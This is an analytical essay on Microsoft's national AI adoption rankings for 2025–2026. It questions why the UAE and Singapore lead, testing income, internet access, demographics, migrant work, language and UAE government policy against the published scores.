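The UAE's share of non-users fell from 40.6 to 26.7 percent, a drop of about a third, while Singapore's fell from 41.4 to 35.7 percent, a drop of about a seventh. Growth might slow when most people already use AI, but that doesn't explain why Singapore grew more slowly, because an even larger share of people use AI in the UAE.

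The adjustment for phone use may explain much of the UAE's larger rise, because it magnifies growth where the mobile ratio is high. If the ratios stayed constant at 3.2 for the UAE and 1.5 for Singapore, the share of people using AI on a computer rose over the year by 4.6 points in the UAE and 3.6 in Singapore. The published scores rose by 13.9 and 5.7 points.

The monthly pace of growth depends on which dates the scores refer to. If each score is an average for its period, the gaps between the midpoints of the periods are six, four and a half, and three months, and the UAE gained about 0.8, 1.4 and 1.1 points a month over them. But Microsoft labelled its May map "March 2026", which suggests the scores describe the end of the quarter. In that case the middle gap is only three months, and the UAE gained about 2 points a month during it. Either way, adoption in both the UAE and Singapore grew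 fastest between the January and May editions.

Singapore's lead over third place hardly changed between the first and fourth editions, rising from 13.3 to 14.4 points. The UAE's lead grew from 14.1 to 23.4 points.

The same ten countries fill the top ten in all four editions, though not always in the same order. In the second quarter of 2026, Ireland (49.9 percent) and France (49.6) passed Norway (49.4), which dropped from third to fifth. Microsoft's *Ireland remains a top global market for AI adoption* had predicted after the May edition that Ireland would exceed 50 percent in the next quarter if it kept growing at the same rate, and that it might overtake Norway. Ireland gained only 1.5 points, compared with 3.8 in the previous edition. The prediction was based on 3.8 points of growth in one quarter, although the earlier score covered half a year.

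### The United States

The United States leads the world in AI models and data centres but ranked 24th in the January report, with 28.3 percent adoption. Microsoft takes this as evidence that leadership in innovation and infrastructure does not by itself produce broad use. That makes sense, because American companies can offer their chatbots abroad as easily as at home, so Americans get no special access to them.

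Changes in the American rank have attracted more attention than they deserve. The United States fell from 23rd to 24th in the second half of 2025 only because South Korea passed it; its own score rose by 2.0 points. In the first quarter of 2026 its score reached 31.3 percent and it climbed to 21st, which Microsoft described as finally starting to move up. It passed Denmark, Germany and Poland, and led Denmark by 0.1 points, Germany by 0.2 and Poland by 0.3.

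In the September edition it was still 21st, but its score had risen by 1.7 points to 33.0 percent. That was more than the world's rise of 1.0 points and almost twice Singapore's 0.9, though the MediaPost headline describes the unchanged rank as a stall.

Microsoft writes that the United States "lags far behind smaller, more highly digitized and AI-focused economies". This is true of the countries at the top of the ranking, but the United States is above the Global North average, by 3.6 points in the January report and 4.2 in September.

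The US gap with the UAE also depends on the scaling for phone use. If the US mobile ratio were 3.2, the highest estimate for the UAE, instead of 1.0, the same AI use on computers would give the US a score of 57 percent instead of 28.3 percent. Without Microsoft's actual ratios, outsiders cannot tell how much of the 36-point gap comes from behaviour and how much from the scaling.

### South Korea

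South Korea rose from 25th place (25.9 percent) to 18th in the January report (30.7 percent), 16th in May (37.1 percent) and 12th in September (40.6 percent). It gained more points than any other country in each of the last three editions, slightly more than the UAE each time. In September it was only 0.1 points behind Australia, according to the figures in البيان.

South Korea rose seven places in the January report partly because it started just below seven countries with scores between 26.0 and 27.9 percent. A rise of a few points was enough to pass them all, but the same rise would not have improved Norway's rank.

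A chart in the January report makes the growth look even faster. In it, Microsoft gives the growth in the number of users from the first to the second half of 2025 as 81.4 percent, but the score rose by only 18.5 percent between those periods. According to the report's text, the growth of more than 80 percent is measured from October 2024, and growth over the same time was 35 percent worldwide and 25 percent in the United States.

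Microsoft attributes South Korea's rise to government policy, AI models that handle Korean better, and a trend for AI-generated images. Some of their dates fit the second half of 2025 better than others.

Microsoft says that between July and November 2025 the South Korean government set up a National AI Strategy Committee, enacted the AI Basic Act, a general law on AI, and announced plans for more science high schools that focus on AI. The date for the law is wrong. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024 and it took effect on 22 January 2026, so it was not in force during either half of 2025. The committee dates from September 2025, but coordinating ministries is a slow way to increase the use of AI. The new schools had only just been announced, so they could not have taught anyone by December.

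The law took effect in the first quarter of 2026, when South Korea made its largest gain. But it mainly supports the industry and imposes duties on AI companies, so it is unlikely to have raised public use by 6.4 points within weeks. Policy may have helped less directly, such as by encouraging use in schools and public offices. Microsoft mentions this encouragement but gives no figures.

To show that AI models have improved in Korean, Microsoft compares three OpenAI models on questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. Microsoft calls GPT-4o the turning point. OpenAI introduced that model and began offering it to free users in May 2024, not in April 2025, when Microsoft says it was released to all users. GPT-4o's image generator became available to everyone around April 2025. The largest improvement in Korean therefore came well before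 the period in question.

GPT-5 fits the timing of South Korea's rise in the second half of 2025 better, since OpenAI released it that August. By May 2026, Microsoft was attributing the rise to GPT-5 alone and no longer cited policy or images as causes.

In April 2025, pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation studio, spread across Korean social media. Users made them with ChatGPT, which many were trying for the first time. The trend began in the first half of the year, so it cannot directly explain new use in the second half.

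The trend could still explain part of the increase in the score. If it permanently raised use by 4 points from the start of April, it would add 2 points to the average for January to June and 4 points to the average for July to December. The score would then rise by 2 points between the two periods even if nobody new started using AI after June. This assumes that the people who started using AI because of the trend kept using it after the trend passed. Microsoft says that engagement data suggest many did, but it does not publish the data.

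Better models are the most convincing of the three causes because they could also explain why South Korea gained another 9.9 points in the first half of 2026, long after the image trend had ended. But the evidence from other Asian countries is mixed. Microsoft reports that 12 of the 15 economies with the fastest relative growth since June 2025 were in Asia, led by South Korea (43 percent), Thailand (36 percent) and Japan (34 percent). It suggests that better support for local languages is a key reason.

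On MMLU, a general knowledge test for AI models, accuracy in Japanese rose from about 50 percent with GPT-3.5 to about 80 percent with GPT-4o. Japan's AI User Share then rose from 16.7 percent in the first half of 2025 to 22.5 percent in early 2026, and 凤凰网 reports 24.7 percent in the September edition. That is still far below South Korea's share, so how well AI models handle each language can't explain the gap between the two countries' shares.

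Microsoft has no direct evidence about language for most of the other fast growers. The benchmark it cites covers 14 languages besides English, but leaves out the main languages of Thailand, Mongolia, Iran, Laos and Turkey, five of the seven economies whose scores grew fastest. It does cover Swahili, but Kenya's score grew by 12 percent, less than the world's 18 percent.

In a year, South Korea narrowed Singapore's lead over it from 32.7 to 23.7 points, but the UAE's lead only from 33.5 to 32.7 points.

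### The Global North and the Global South

The gap in AI adoption between the richer North and the poorer South has grown in every edition. According to RYT9, the North includes the United States, South Korea, Japan, Israel and New Zealand, while the South includes most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia.

| Period | North (%) | South (%) | Gap (points) | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
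| First half of 2025 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 1.78 |

In January, Microsoft wrote that use in the North had grown almost twice as fast as in the South. This is correct in percentage points, 1.8 against 1.0, but in relative terms the two grew at nearly the same rate, 7.9 and 7.6 percent. The gap in points widened mostly because the North started from a higher level. The last column of the table shows that the ratio between them also changed little over the whole year. A person in the North was about 1.75 times as likely to use AI as a person in the South at the start, and about 1.78 times as likely at the end.

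The world adoption rate is much closer to the South's than to the North's, which implies that about four in five people of working age live in the South. At the January rates, the South therefore has roughly two thirds of all AI users, despite its lower rate.

Microsoft attributes the gap in AI use between North and South to limited electricity, internet access and digital skills in the South. According to its May figures, about 90 percent of people in the North use the internet, compared with 66 percent in the South. Dividing AI use by internet use suggests that about 31 percent of internet users in the North and 23 percent in the South use AI. This shrinks the gap from 12 points to about 7, so internet access explains a good part of it but not all. The calculation is approximate because the internet figures cover people of all ages.

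DeepSeek, whose chatbot is free, has spread mostly where people cannot easily use or pay for American services. Microsoft estimates its market share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia, and says that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. Microsoft credits the price, the openly available model, which others can download and build on, and promotion through partners such as the Chinese technology company Huawei. Hardly anyone uses DeepSeek in Israel and South Korea, where people already had alternatives that suited them. Its market share is high in some countries where few people use AI, such as Belarus, where 8.4 percent of working-age people do, and Cuba, where 6.1 percent do. If market share means share of AI users, DeepSeek reaches about 5 percent of working-age people in Belarus and 3 percent in Cuba.

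## Income, internet access and population in the two countries

The UAE and Singapore had advantages before either government had an AI policy. Both are rich, nearly everyone in them is online, and most residents live in cities. Several other countries have the same advantages but much lower scores, so comparing them with the UAE and Singapore helps show how much of the lead these advantages explain.

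### Income

AI use rises with income across the world. Misra and colleagues describe a funnel with four stages: electricity, internet access, digital skills and AI use. People without electricity can rarely go online, people who are never online seldom learn digital skills, and people without those skills struggle to use a chatbot. They plot the share of people who reach each stage against GDP per head, the value of what a country produces in a year divided by its population. All four shares rise with income, and each is smaller than the one before it.

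The evidence on digital skills is the weakest. It comes from the World Bank's Digital Adoption Index, which dates from 2016 and measures how far businesses, people and governments have adopted digital technology, not what people can do with it.

The funnel helps explain why Zambia, at 12 percent, scores below Norway. It is less useful for explaining why Singapore scores above Norway, because nearly everyone in Singapore and Norway has electricity and internet access.

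The rank correlation between countries' GDP per head and their AI User Share is 0.83, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relationship. Part of this correlation comes from the method, because the device factor raises scores in countries with more computers. The correlation also doesn't measure how far ahead the UAE is, because it uses only the order of countries, and the UAE would be first with 60 percent or 99 percent.

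The relationship between income and AI use disappears among rich countries. For the 20 economies listed in the paper's appendix with a GDP per head above $40,000, the rank correlation is about zero (−0.04). France, New Zealand, the UAE and the United Kingdom have the lowest incomes of the 20 but are all in the top seven for AI use. Switzerland and the United States are second and fifth in income but 14th and 19th in AI use.

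Ten countries have a GDP per head within $7,000 of the UAE's $49,041. Their AI adoption scores averaged 33 percent in the first half of 2025, and the highest was France's, at 41 percent. The UAE scored 59 percent. Singapore, with a GDP per head of $84,734, also scored 59 percent, while the five other countries above $80,000 averaged 36 percent. Income therefore accounts for a score in the thirties and leaves 22 to 27 points unexplained.

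Misra and colleagues similarly find that most high-income countries have adoption rates between 25 and 45 percent, and they call the UAE and Singapore outliers. They suggest that the levelling off may indicate a ceiling on adoption under current conditions. If so, the ceiling has since risen, because Ireland reached 49.9 percent in the September 2026 edition.

Income also predicts the wrong order for the two leaders, since Singapore's GDP per head is 1.7 times the UAE's. GDP per head overstates what people in Singapore earn, because part of what the country produces goes to foreign owners and workers. SingStat (2026), the national statistics office, puts GDP per head at 129,194 Singapore dollars in 2025 and national income per head at 107,365, which is 17 percent lower. Even after that reduction, Singapore is much richer than the UAE.

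### Internet access

The UAE has had 100 internet users per 100 people every year since 2020, according to World Bank data reproduced in FRED's *Internet users for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). For Singapore, SingStat's *Statistics Singapore Newsletter* (2025) reports 165 mobile subscriptions per 100 people and wired broadband in 93 percent of homes.

The appendix to the methods paper also gives each country's AI users as a share of its internet users. These are some of the figures, all for the first half of 2025:

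| Country | GDP per head ($) | AI User Share (%) | Share of internet users (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 49,041 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| Singapore | 84,734 | 58.6 | 61.4 |
| Norway | 87,925 | 45.3 | 45.7 |
| France | 44,691 | 40.9 | 45.5 |
| Ireland | 103,888 | 41.7 | 43.0 |
| New Zealand | 48,281 | 37.6 | 38.9 |
| Qatar | 80,196 | 35.7 | 35.8 |
| United States | 82,769 | 26.3 | 28.0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 32,094 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
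| Kuwait | 33,730 | 17.7 | 17.8 |

Among internet users, Singapore was ahead of the UAE by two points. Adjusting the January scores the same way would put Singapore at 63.8 percent and the UAE at 64.0. But this probably overstates Singapore's share, because the internet figures cover people of all ages, and the few people in Singapore who are offline are probably mostly over 64 and so outside the working-age population.

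Accounting for internet access hardly changes the lead of the UAE and Singapore over other rich countries, because access is nearly universal in Norway, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait too.

### Age and nationality

The two populations have less in common than the two scores suggest.

| Measure | UAE | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Urban population | 85.8% (2024) | 100% |
| Median age | 31.6 years (2026) | 43.7 years, citizens only (2025) |
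| Aged 65 and over | 1.8% (2026) | 20.7% of citizens (2025) |
| Foreign residents | 88.5% (2024) | 40% (2025) |

The UAE's urban share is a World Bank figure from Country Compare's *United Arab Emirates* (2026), and its age figures are United Nations projections from *United Arab Emirates Population Pyramid (2026)*. The age figures for Singaporean citizens come from VietnamPlus' *Singapore’s population now at 6.11 million* (2025).

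The UAE's residents are young. In Dubai, its largest city, 60.4 percent are under 35, as Ata reports in *Six in ten Dubai residents are under 35 as population surges*. Young adults use AI more than older ones, so this should raise the UAE's score. But a young population can't be the reason both countries lead, because Singapore's citizens are much older. Singapore's many pensioners don't lower its score directly, since the score leaves out everyone over 64.

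The foreign share of the UAE's population is uncertain. *Total population residing in the UAE by sex*, from GLMM, a research programme on Gulf migration, gives an official total of 11.3 million people in 2024 and notes that the published statistics do not separate citizens from foreigners. The 88.5 percent figure comes from *Demographics of the United Arab Emirates* on Kris Yotam's wiki, which lists higher shares only for Qatar and the Vatican.

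*Population in Brief 2025*, an official report by Singapore's National Population and Talent Division, counts 3.66 million citizens, 0.54 million foreigners with permanent residence and 1.91 million other foreigners, mostly workers, domestic helpers, dependants and students.

Wealth, internet access and a young migrant workforce do not seem to be enough to produce a score above 60 percent. Qatar is richer than the UAE, with equally good internet access and an even larger share of foreigners, yet it scored 38.3 percent in the January ranking, about 26 points less than the UAE. Kuwait, another rich Gulf state with many migrant workers, scored 19.1 percent.

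### Comparing cities with countries

Singapore's score covers a single city, while the scores for Norway and France are averages across cities, towns and countryside. If people in cities use AI more, the ranking favours city-states. Microsoft has no score for Hong Kong, which would be the obvious comparison.

Microsoft's data for the United States provide another test of this. *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates AI use in every American county for the first quarter of 2026. It combines Microsoft's usage records with a statistical model that also draws on neighbouring counties, the state, residents' ages and whether the county is urban or rural. The less data a county has, the more its estimate depends on the model. The paper then scales all the estimates so that the average matches the national score of 31.3 percent.

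The table sets some of the results beside the two leaders' scores for the same quarter.

| Place | AI User Share, first quarter of 2026 (%) |
|---|---|
| Williamsburg, Virginia | 73.7 |
| UAE | 70.1 |
| Brazos County, Texas | 64.5 |
| Singapore | 63.4 |
| District of Columbia | 40.6 |
| Maryland | 36.3 |
| US metropolitan counties | 32.9 |
| US rural counties | 16.2 |

People in American metropolitan counties are twice as likely to use AI as people in rural ones. Juan Lavista Ferres, the director of Microsoft's research group, says a big gap remains even after controlling for age and wealth (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *America's new AI map shows something surprising*).

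Leaving out the countryside would raise the American score by only 1.6 points, from 31.3 to 32.9 percent, because so few people live there. Microsoft's figures imply that 86 to 90 percent of working-age Americans are in metropolitan counties. The UAE, with 85.8 percent of its people in urban areas, may be no more urban than the United States, although the definitions differ.

No US state comes near 60 percent. Maryland leads with 36.3 percent, followed by Utah with 35.7 and Texas with 35.3, according to Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026). The District of Columbia, the closest American equivalent to a city-state, reaches 40.6 percent in Lichtenberg's article. Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026) reports that the 35 largest metropolitan areas range from almost 40 percent in Washington to just over 25 percent in Pittsburgh, which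 is below the national average.

The only American places with AI use above 60 percent in these reports are college towns. Williamsburg is home to the College of William & Mary, and Brazos County to Texas A&M University. All of the top 15 counties have a college or university, and 13 of them are in the top 5 percent of counties for share of residents aged 18 to 24. Some of this pattern may come from the model, which uses residents' ages to estimate AI use where data are limited.

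Microsoft's method can produce scores as high as the UAE's in places with unusual populations, such as college towns, but students don't make up a large share of the population in either the UAE or Singapore.

One weakness of the American comparison is that Microsoft ties the county figures to a national score that reflects how much Americans use phones. If the US mobile ratio is 1.0, Washington's 40 percent corresponds to about 23 percent of people using AI on a computer. With a ratio of 1.5, MediaOne's figure for Singapore, the same computer use would give Washington a score of 49 percent, still well below Singapore's. With a ratio of 3.2, the highest estimate for the UAE, Washington's score would be 78 percent, above the UAE's. City life therefore seems a poor explanation for Singapore's lead, but the comparison with the UAE depends on mobile ratios that Microsoft has not published.

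In the American paper, Misra and colleagues also say that tourism and errors in locating internet addresses make counties hard to measure, a problem the international paper does not discuss. They replaced the estimates for 268 of 3,143 counties, partly because some had far more Microsoft users than the resident population would suggest. The UAE and Singapore receive many business travellers, who carry laptops and probably use AI more than most people. If Microsoft counts these visitors as local users, both countries' scores are too high.

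### Migrant workers and the UAE's score

AI use also varies with the kind of work people do. In the United States, Misra and colleagues find more AI use in counties with more jobs in professional services, information, health care and finance, and less in counties with more manufacturing, farming, construction and mining. This holds after they control for age, income and how urban the county is, though they warn that it doesn't show cause.

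Singapore fits this pattern well. In 2025, 64.2 percent of employed residents (citizens and permanent residents) were professionals, managers, executives or technicians, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Labour Force in Singapore Advance Release 2025* (2025). Many foreign workers hold work permits for jobs in construction, shipyards, factories and services, according to the National Population and Talent Division's *Overall Population* (2026), so the share among all workers is lower.

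The UAE fits much less well. Rasheed, in *UAE among world's lowest in unemployment*, reports that, in the official labour force survey for 2024, 81.4 percent of people aged 15 and over were working or looking for work and 1.9 percent of those were unemployed, so about 80 in every 100 people had a job. The next table divides these 100 people by occupation. The survey includes people over 64, but the UAE has so few of them that the result should be close to the figure for Microsoft's age group.

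| Group | Share of employed people (%) | Out of 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, professionals and technicians | 34 | 27 |
| Clerical, sales and service workers | 20 | 16 |
| Craft workers and machine operators | 28 | 22 |
| Domestic and support workers | 17 | 14 |
| Not employed | – | 20 |

About 36 of the 100 are therefore manual workers. The 2023 survey, which GLMM's *UAE* reproduces, classifies jobs a little differently but shows a similar share, with 41.5 percent of employed people in craft, machine-operating and elementary jobs (simple manual work such as cleaning and labouring).

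The shares are more useful than the absolute numbers, which are inconsistent. A labour force of 9.4 million and a participation rate of 81.4 percent imply 11.5 million people aged 15 and over, but the official population of all ages is 11.3 million.

The other 64 people are those who don't do manual work, including students, homemakers and the unemployed. If all of them used AI and no manual worker did, the score would be about 64 percent, the UAE's figure in January. Some of those 64 people surely don't use AI, so if the score is accurate, many manual workers must. Suppose that AI is used by 85 percent of managers, professionals and technicians, and by 60 percent of clerical, sales and service workers and people without a job. That makes about 45 users, so 19 of the 36 manual workers, more than half, would also have to use AI to reach 64 percent. In September 2026, when the score was 73.3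 percent, at least nine of the 36 would have to use it even if everybody else did.

One reply is that manual workers can use chatbots on their phones, without a computer. Internet use in the UAE is close to universal, and the main chatbots have free versions. Someone who works among speakers of several languages could use one to translate a message or fill in a form, for example.

That is plausible, but the score can't confirm it, because Misra and colleagues infer phone use rather than observing it. The device factor doesn't solve this either. If it is close to 1 for the UAE, the calculation treats labourers without a computer as if they had one and used AI on it as often as office workers do.

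AI use in migrant workers' home countries gives some reason to doubt the UAE's score. Indians are about 38 percent of the UAE's population and Pakistanis 17 percent, according to Kris Yotam's wiki, with smaller groups from Bangladesh, the Philippines, Iran and Egypt. The share of internet users who use AI in these home countries averages 22 percent, weighted by the size of each group in the UAE. The UAE's score on the same basis was 59 percent. Migrants may well use AI more than people at home, since they are mostly of working age and include many engineers, accountants and managers, but they would have to use it far more for the UAE's score to be right.

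A score of 64 percent for the whole working-age population is therefore possible but looks high. If it is accurate for everyone outside manual work, and manual workers are half as likely to use AI, the national figure would be about 52 percent, below Singapore's 60.9 but still above Norway's 46.4. Singapore's score would also fall if its migrant workers use AI less than Microsoft assumes, though probably by less, because they are a smaller part of its population.

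### English as a working language

English is the main language of government, business and schools in Singapore, and the common language of the many nationalities in the UAE. This could raise AI use, because companies train chatbots largely on English text. Other languages have far less text. The National's *A new report from Microsoft examines which countries are most proficient* (2025) quotes Microsoft as saying that German has over 500 times more digital content than Swahili, which has over 200 million speakers.

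Some of the January scores support this explanation. Ireland scored 44.6 percent, New Zealand 40.5, the United Kingdom 38.9 and Australia 36.9, all far above the Global North's average of 24.7. But Norway, France and Spain, where English is not the main language, did at least as well. Many Norwegians speak excellent English, which might help to explain Norway's score, but excellent English is less common in France and Spain.

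The United States is the clearest evidence against English as an explanation. Americans speak English and live in the country that produces most of the leading chatbots, yet their score was 28.3 percent, about the same as Germany's and Poland's. Ireland was 16.3 points ahead of the United States and 16.3 points behind Singapore. Among poorer countries, the Philippines and Vietnam have similar incomes. English is an official language only in the Philippines, yet the Philippines scored 17 percent in the first half of 2025, compared with 21 percent for Vietnam.

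Any advantage from English should also shrink as chatbots improve in other languages, as they have in Korean. But neither country's lead over third place has shrunk since the first edition.

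## Government policy in the United Arab Emirates

The UAE's score is more than 20 points higher than its income and internet access would predict. Microsoft attributes the country's lead to its government. In October 2017, five years before ChatGPT, the UAE appointed the world's first minister for AI and launched a national AI strategy covering nine sectors. Public bodies then began using AI in their services, regulators opened sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules), and new visas attracted skilled workers. Microsoft argues that residents adopted chatbots quickly because they already knew and trusted AI.

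Most of these measures are real, but it is doubtful how much they changed what residents do, because most of them involved officials and companies. The UAE has roughly nine million people of working age, so raising its score by one percentage point takes about 90,000 new users. The UAE already led the ranking in the first half of 2025, with more than five million users, so measures that began later cannot explain how it took the lead.

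| Measure | Start | People it reached directly |
|---|---|---|
| Minister for AI | 2017 | Almost none |
| National AI strategy | 2017 | Officials and companies in the chosen sectors |
| AI in public services | About 2017 | Possibly millions, but rarely with generative AI before 2023 |
| Regulatory sandboxes | 2016 | Companies running trials, and their customers |
| Long-term visas | 2019 | Skilled workers, investors and their families |
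| OpenAI agreement | May 2025 | No confirmed benefit for individuals |
| AI lessons in state schools | August 2025 | About 1 percent of working-age people |
| Microsoft's training pledge | Target date 2027 | One million people, if Microsoft meets it |

### The minister, the strategy and public services

The UAE government's page *UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* confirms the October 2017 launch and calls the strategy the first of its kind in the world, although Canada and Japan had published national AI strategies in March 2017 and China in July. Canada, Japan and China scored 35.0, 19.1 and 16.3 percent in the January ranking, so an early strategy does not by itself lead to high use.

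The official page for the UAE's strategy lists aims that include better government performance, first place in AI investment and a new market of high economic value. Getting residents to use AI was not the main aim. In the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs announcement (2017), Prime Minister Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid called AI "the new wave after the Smart Government", meaning the next stage after moving public services online and onto phones. The strategy's nine sectors were transport, health, space, renewable energy, water, technology, education, the environment and traffic. Apart from education, these sectors have little to do with whether people use chatbots at home.

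A longer plan, the UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, followed in 2019. The first two of its eight objectives are to build a reputation as an AI destination and to make priority sectors more competitive by using AI. The priorities of the first phase are energy, logistics, tourism, health care and cyber security, according to Dubai Media Incorporated's *We want AI to be present in our daily life*. The plan is mostly an industrial policy, though it also has a chapter on training regional talent.

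Microsoft's argument is most plausible when applied to public services, because nearly everyone uses them. Dubai's electricity and water authority introduced a customer chatbot called Rammas in 2017, and Dubai's airport began testing a facial-recognition passport gate in 2018. People who had used these systems for years may have been less wary of ChatGPT.

But those systems were very different from ChatGPT, and using a face-recognition gate doesn't teach people to draft a letter with AI. Banks and phone companies in many countries also had simple customer chatbots by then. Many of the UAE's foreign residents arrived after 2017 and missed part of the five years of preparation that Microsoft describes. Microsoft has no figures on how many residents used AI in public services before ChatGPT, or whether they adopted chatbots sooner than others.

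Government apps have since added generative AI. U-Ask, a federal chatbot, answers questions about public services, and TAMM, Abu Dhabi's app for government services, has an AI assistant. Using them probably doesn't raise the country's score unless it leads people to also use products such as ChatGPT and Copilot, because Microsoft counts visits to those products.

### Sandboxes, visas and light regulation

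The UAE's first regulatory sandbox opened in 2016 in Abu Dhabi's financial centre, for companies testing new financial products. In 2019 the federal government created a broader scheme for technologies that existing law did not cover, such as self-driving vehicles. Sandboxes help companies that need a licence or an exemption, so they can hardly explain why people use ChatGPT, which needed neither.

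A better argument for light regulation is that it lets foreign companies offer new products without delay. Some AI products reached the European Union months after other markets, and Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023. Even so, Ireland, France and Spain rank in the top six despite being subject to EU law, while the United States, which has no general federal AI law, had an adoption rate of only 28.3 percent.

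The golden visa, which the UAE introduced in 2019, offers residence for up to ten years to investors, scientists, doctors and other skilled people, including AI specialists. Golden visa holders probably use AI more than most residents, but they have little effect on the country's ranking. If a visa scheme brought in 90,000 people who all used AI, the national score would rise by less than half a point, because more than half of the existing population already uses AI and the newcomers also increase the total population. Visas for AI specialists may still matter a lot to the country's AI companies.

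### Schools and training

In May 2025, the UAE announced that AI would become a subject in all state schools, from kindergarten to the final year, and lessons began in the school year that started that August. Most foreign children attend private schools, citizens are only about one in nine residents, and Microsoft counts only pupils aged 15 and over, so the lessons reach roughly 1 percent of the people it measures. They may affect the ranking in ten years, but they began too late to explain the UAE's lead in the first half of 2025.

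Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption* also mentions a national AI summer camp that has run for seven years. The camp started early enough to have contributed to the lead, but it is unlikely to have reached much of the workforce, which is mostly adult migrants.

Microsoft has made the largest training pledge, and so helps to carry out the policy that it credits for the UAE's lead. In a press release carried by Zawya after the May 2026 edition, the company set a target of teaching AI skills to one million people in the country by 2027. The programme is also meant to train over 55,000 civil servants and over 250,000 students and teachers.

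One million people would be about 11 percent of the working-age population. The UAE's score rose by 9.3 points between the January and September editions, or about 840,000 people, so the pledge is large enough to noticeably affect the score. The effect would be much smaller if many of the people who sign up for AI courses already use AI, which seems likely. The release gives a target but not the number of people who have finished a course.

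### The agreement with OpenAI

On 22 May 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a data centre project in Abu Dhabi. The company wrote in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that the UAE would become "the first country in the world to enable ChatGPT nationwide". News sites soon reported that every resident would get a free subscription to ChatGPT Plus, which normally costs $20 a month.

The Khaleej Times (2025), a Dubai newspaper, found that these reports cited no direct source and seemed to be based on that one sentence. On 28 May, Emirates 24/7 reported in *No Free ChatGPT Plus Subscriptions in the UAE* (2025) that the agreement did not include free individual subscriptions. The German technology site Heise called the gift an apparent hoax in *ChatGPT Plus for everyone*.

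One contrary account, IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*, reports that OpenAI said an enhanced version of ChatGPT would be free nationwide. However, OpenAI's announcement does not mention prices, Plus or an enhanced version. The announcement is better evidence than a second-hand report, so the claim of free subscriptions was most likely a misunderstanding.

The meaning of "enable ChatGPT nationwide" is not entirely clear, because people in the UAE could already use both the free and the paid version. OpenAI says the partnership will support the use of its tools in government, energy, health care, education and transport. Varghese describes it similarly in *Is ChatGPT Plus free in the UAE?*, and Heise reports that ChatGPT was expected to become part of public platforms, government apps, schools and health organisations. On this reading, the agreement covers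 use by institutions and gives individuals nothing to sign up for.

The rumour may have led some people to try the free version, and anyone who visits once counts as a user. But the announcement came less than six weeks before the end of the first half of 2025, so it can have contributed very little to the UAE's 59.4 percent for that period.

### Measures of 2026

Most of the 2026 measures concern the government's own work. Al Jundi's *UAE 2026* reports that the cabinet's development council became the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, which oversees programmes to speed up government use of AI. The UAE also launched an AI platform for foreign trade. Abu Dhabi plans to train 20,000 government employees in AI by the end of the year, according to a headline accompanying Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026).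 Those employees equal about 0.2 percent of the country's working-age population.

On 2 November, OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi:

- The emirate's government will use OpenAI's models to help officials check applications for permits and certificates against its rules. The first pilot covers food imports.
- ADNOC, the state oil company, will use the models across its operations.
- Mubadala, a state investment company, will use them to analyse investments and assess risks.
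- Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, will work with OpenAI for five years to promote AI in government, business and education throughout the UAE.

Stanciuc (2026) explains in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that officials still make the final decisions in the permit project. Essaid (2026) reports in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* that the partnership began early in the year and should shorten processing from days to minutes. An importer would get a faster answer without having to use a chatbot. The five-year agreement could bring AI to far more people, because it includes schools and businesses.

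OpenAI also had a financial reason to strengthen its ties with the country. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) reports that the company was seeking Middle Eastern investors for a very large funding round.

The November deals cannot have affected the latest score, which covers April to June, and they do not explain why the UAE's score rose from 64.0 to 70.1 percent in the May edition. In the press release on Zawya, Amr Kamel, the head of Microsoft in the UAE, attributed that growth to "deliberate, long-term investment". Long-term investment might explain a high level of use, but not why growth sped up at the start of 2026.

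### Trust in AI

Microsoft's evidence that policy changed residents' attitudes is a survey by Edelman, a public relations firm. According to the January report, about 67 percent of people in the UAE trust AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States and an average of 32 percent in Western Europe.

The figures come from the technology edition of Edelman's *Trust and the Crisis of Grievance* (2025). Edelman asked half of its sample in each of 28 countries to rate their trust in AI on a nine-point scale, and counted the top four answers as trust. In the UAE, about 575 people were asked, with a margin of error of 5.4 points. The gap between the UAE and the United States is far too large to be due to chance.

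The survey's timing is a bigger problem for Microsoft's argument. The survey took place in October and November 2024, according to the Asia-Pacific edition of the same report, two years after ChatGPT came out, so it cannot show that residents trusted AI beforehand. Edelman also offered the UAE questionnaire only in English and Arabic, although it set quotas for nationality. Migrant workers who read neither language well could not easily take part, so the 67 percent figure may not hold for them.

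The table compares trust with AI User Share in the second half of 2025. Axios' *Trust in AI is much higher in China than in the U.S* names most of the countries.

| Country | Trust in AI (%) | AI User Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 77 | 15.7 |
| Nigeria | 76 | 9.3 (regional average) |
| China | 72 | 16.3 |
| UAE | 67 | 64.0 |
| Singapore | probably below 57 | 60.9 |
| United States | 32 | 28.3 |
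| Canada | 30 | 35.0 |
| Germany | 29 | 28.6 |
| Netherlands | 29 | 38.9 |
| United Kingdom | 28 | 38.9 |
| Australia | 25 | 36.9 |
| Ireland | 24 | 44.6 |

In the Asia-Pacific edition, Edelman reports that 57 percent of Singaporeans with few grievances against business, government and the rich trust AI. Across the region, people with more grievances trust AI less, so Singapore's overall figure is probably below 57 percent, which would be at least ten points lower than the UAE's. The two countries' AI use was almost the same in the first half of 2025.

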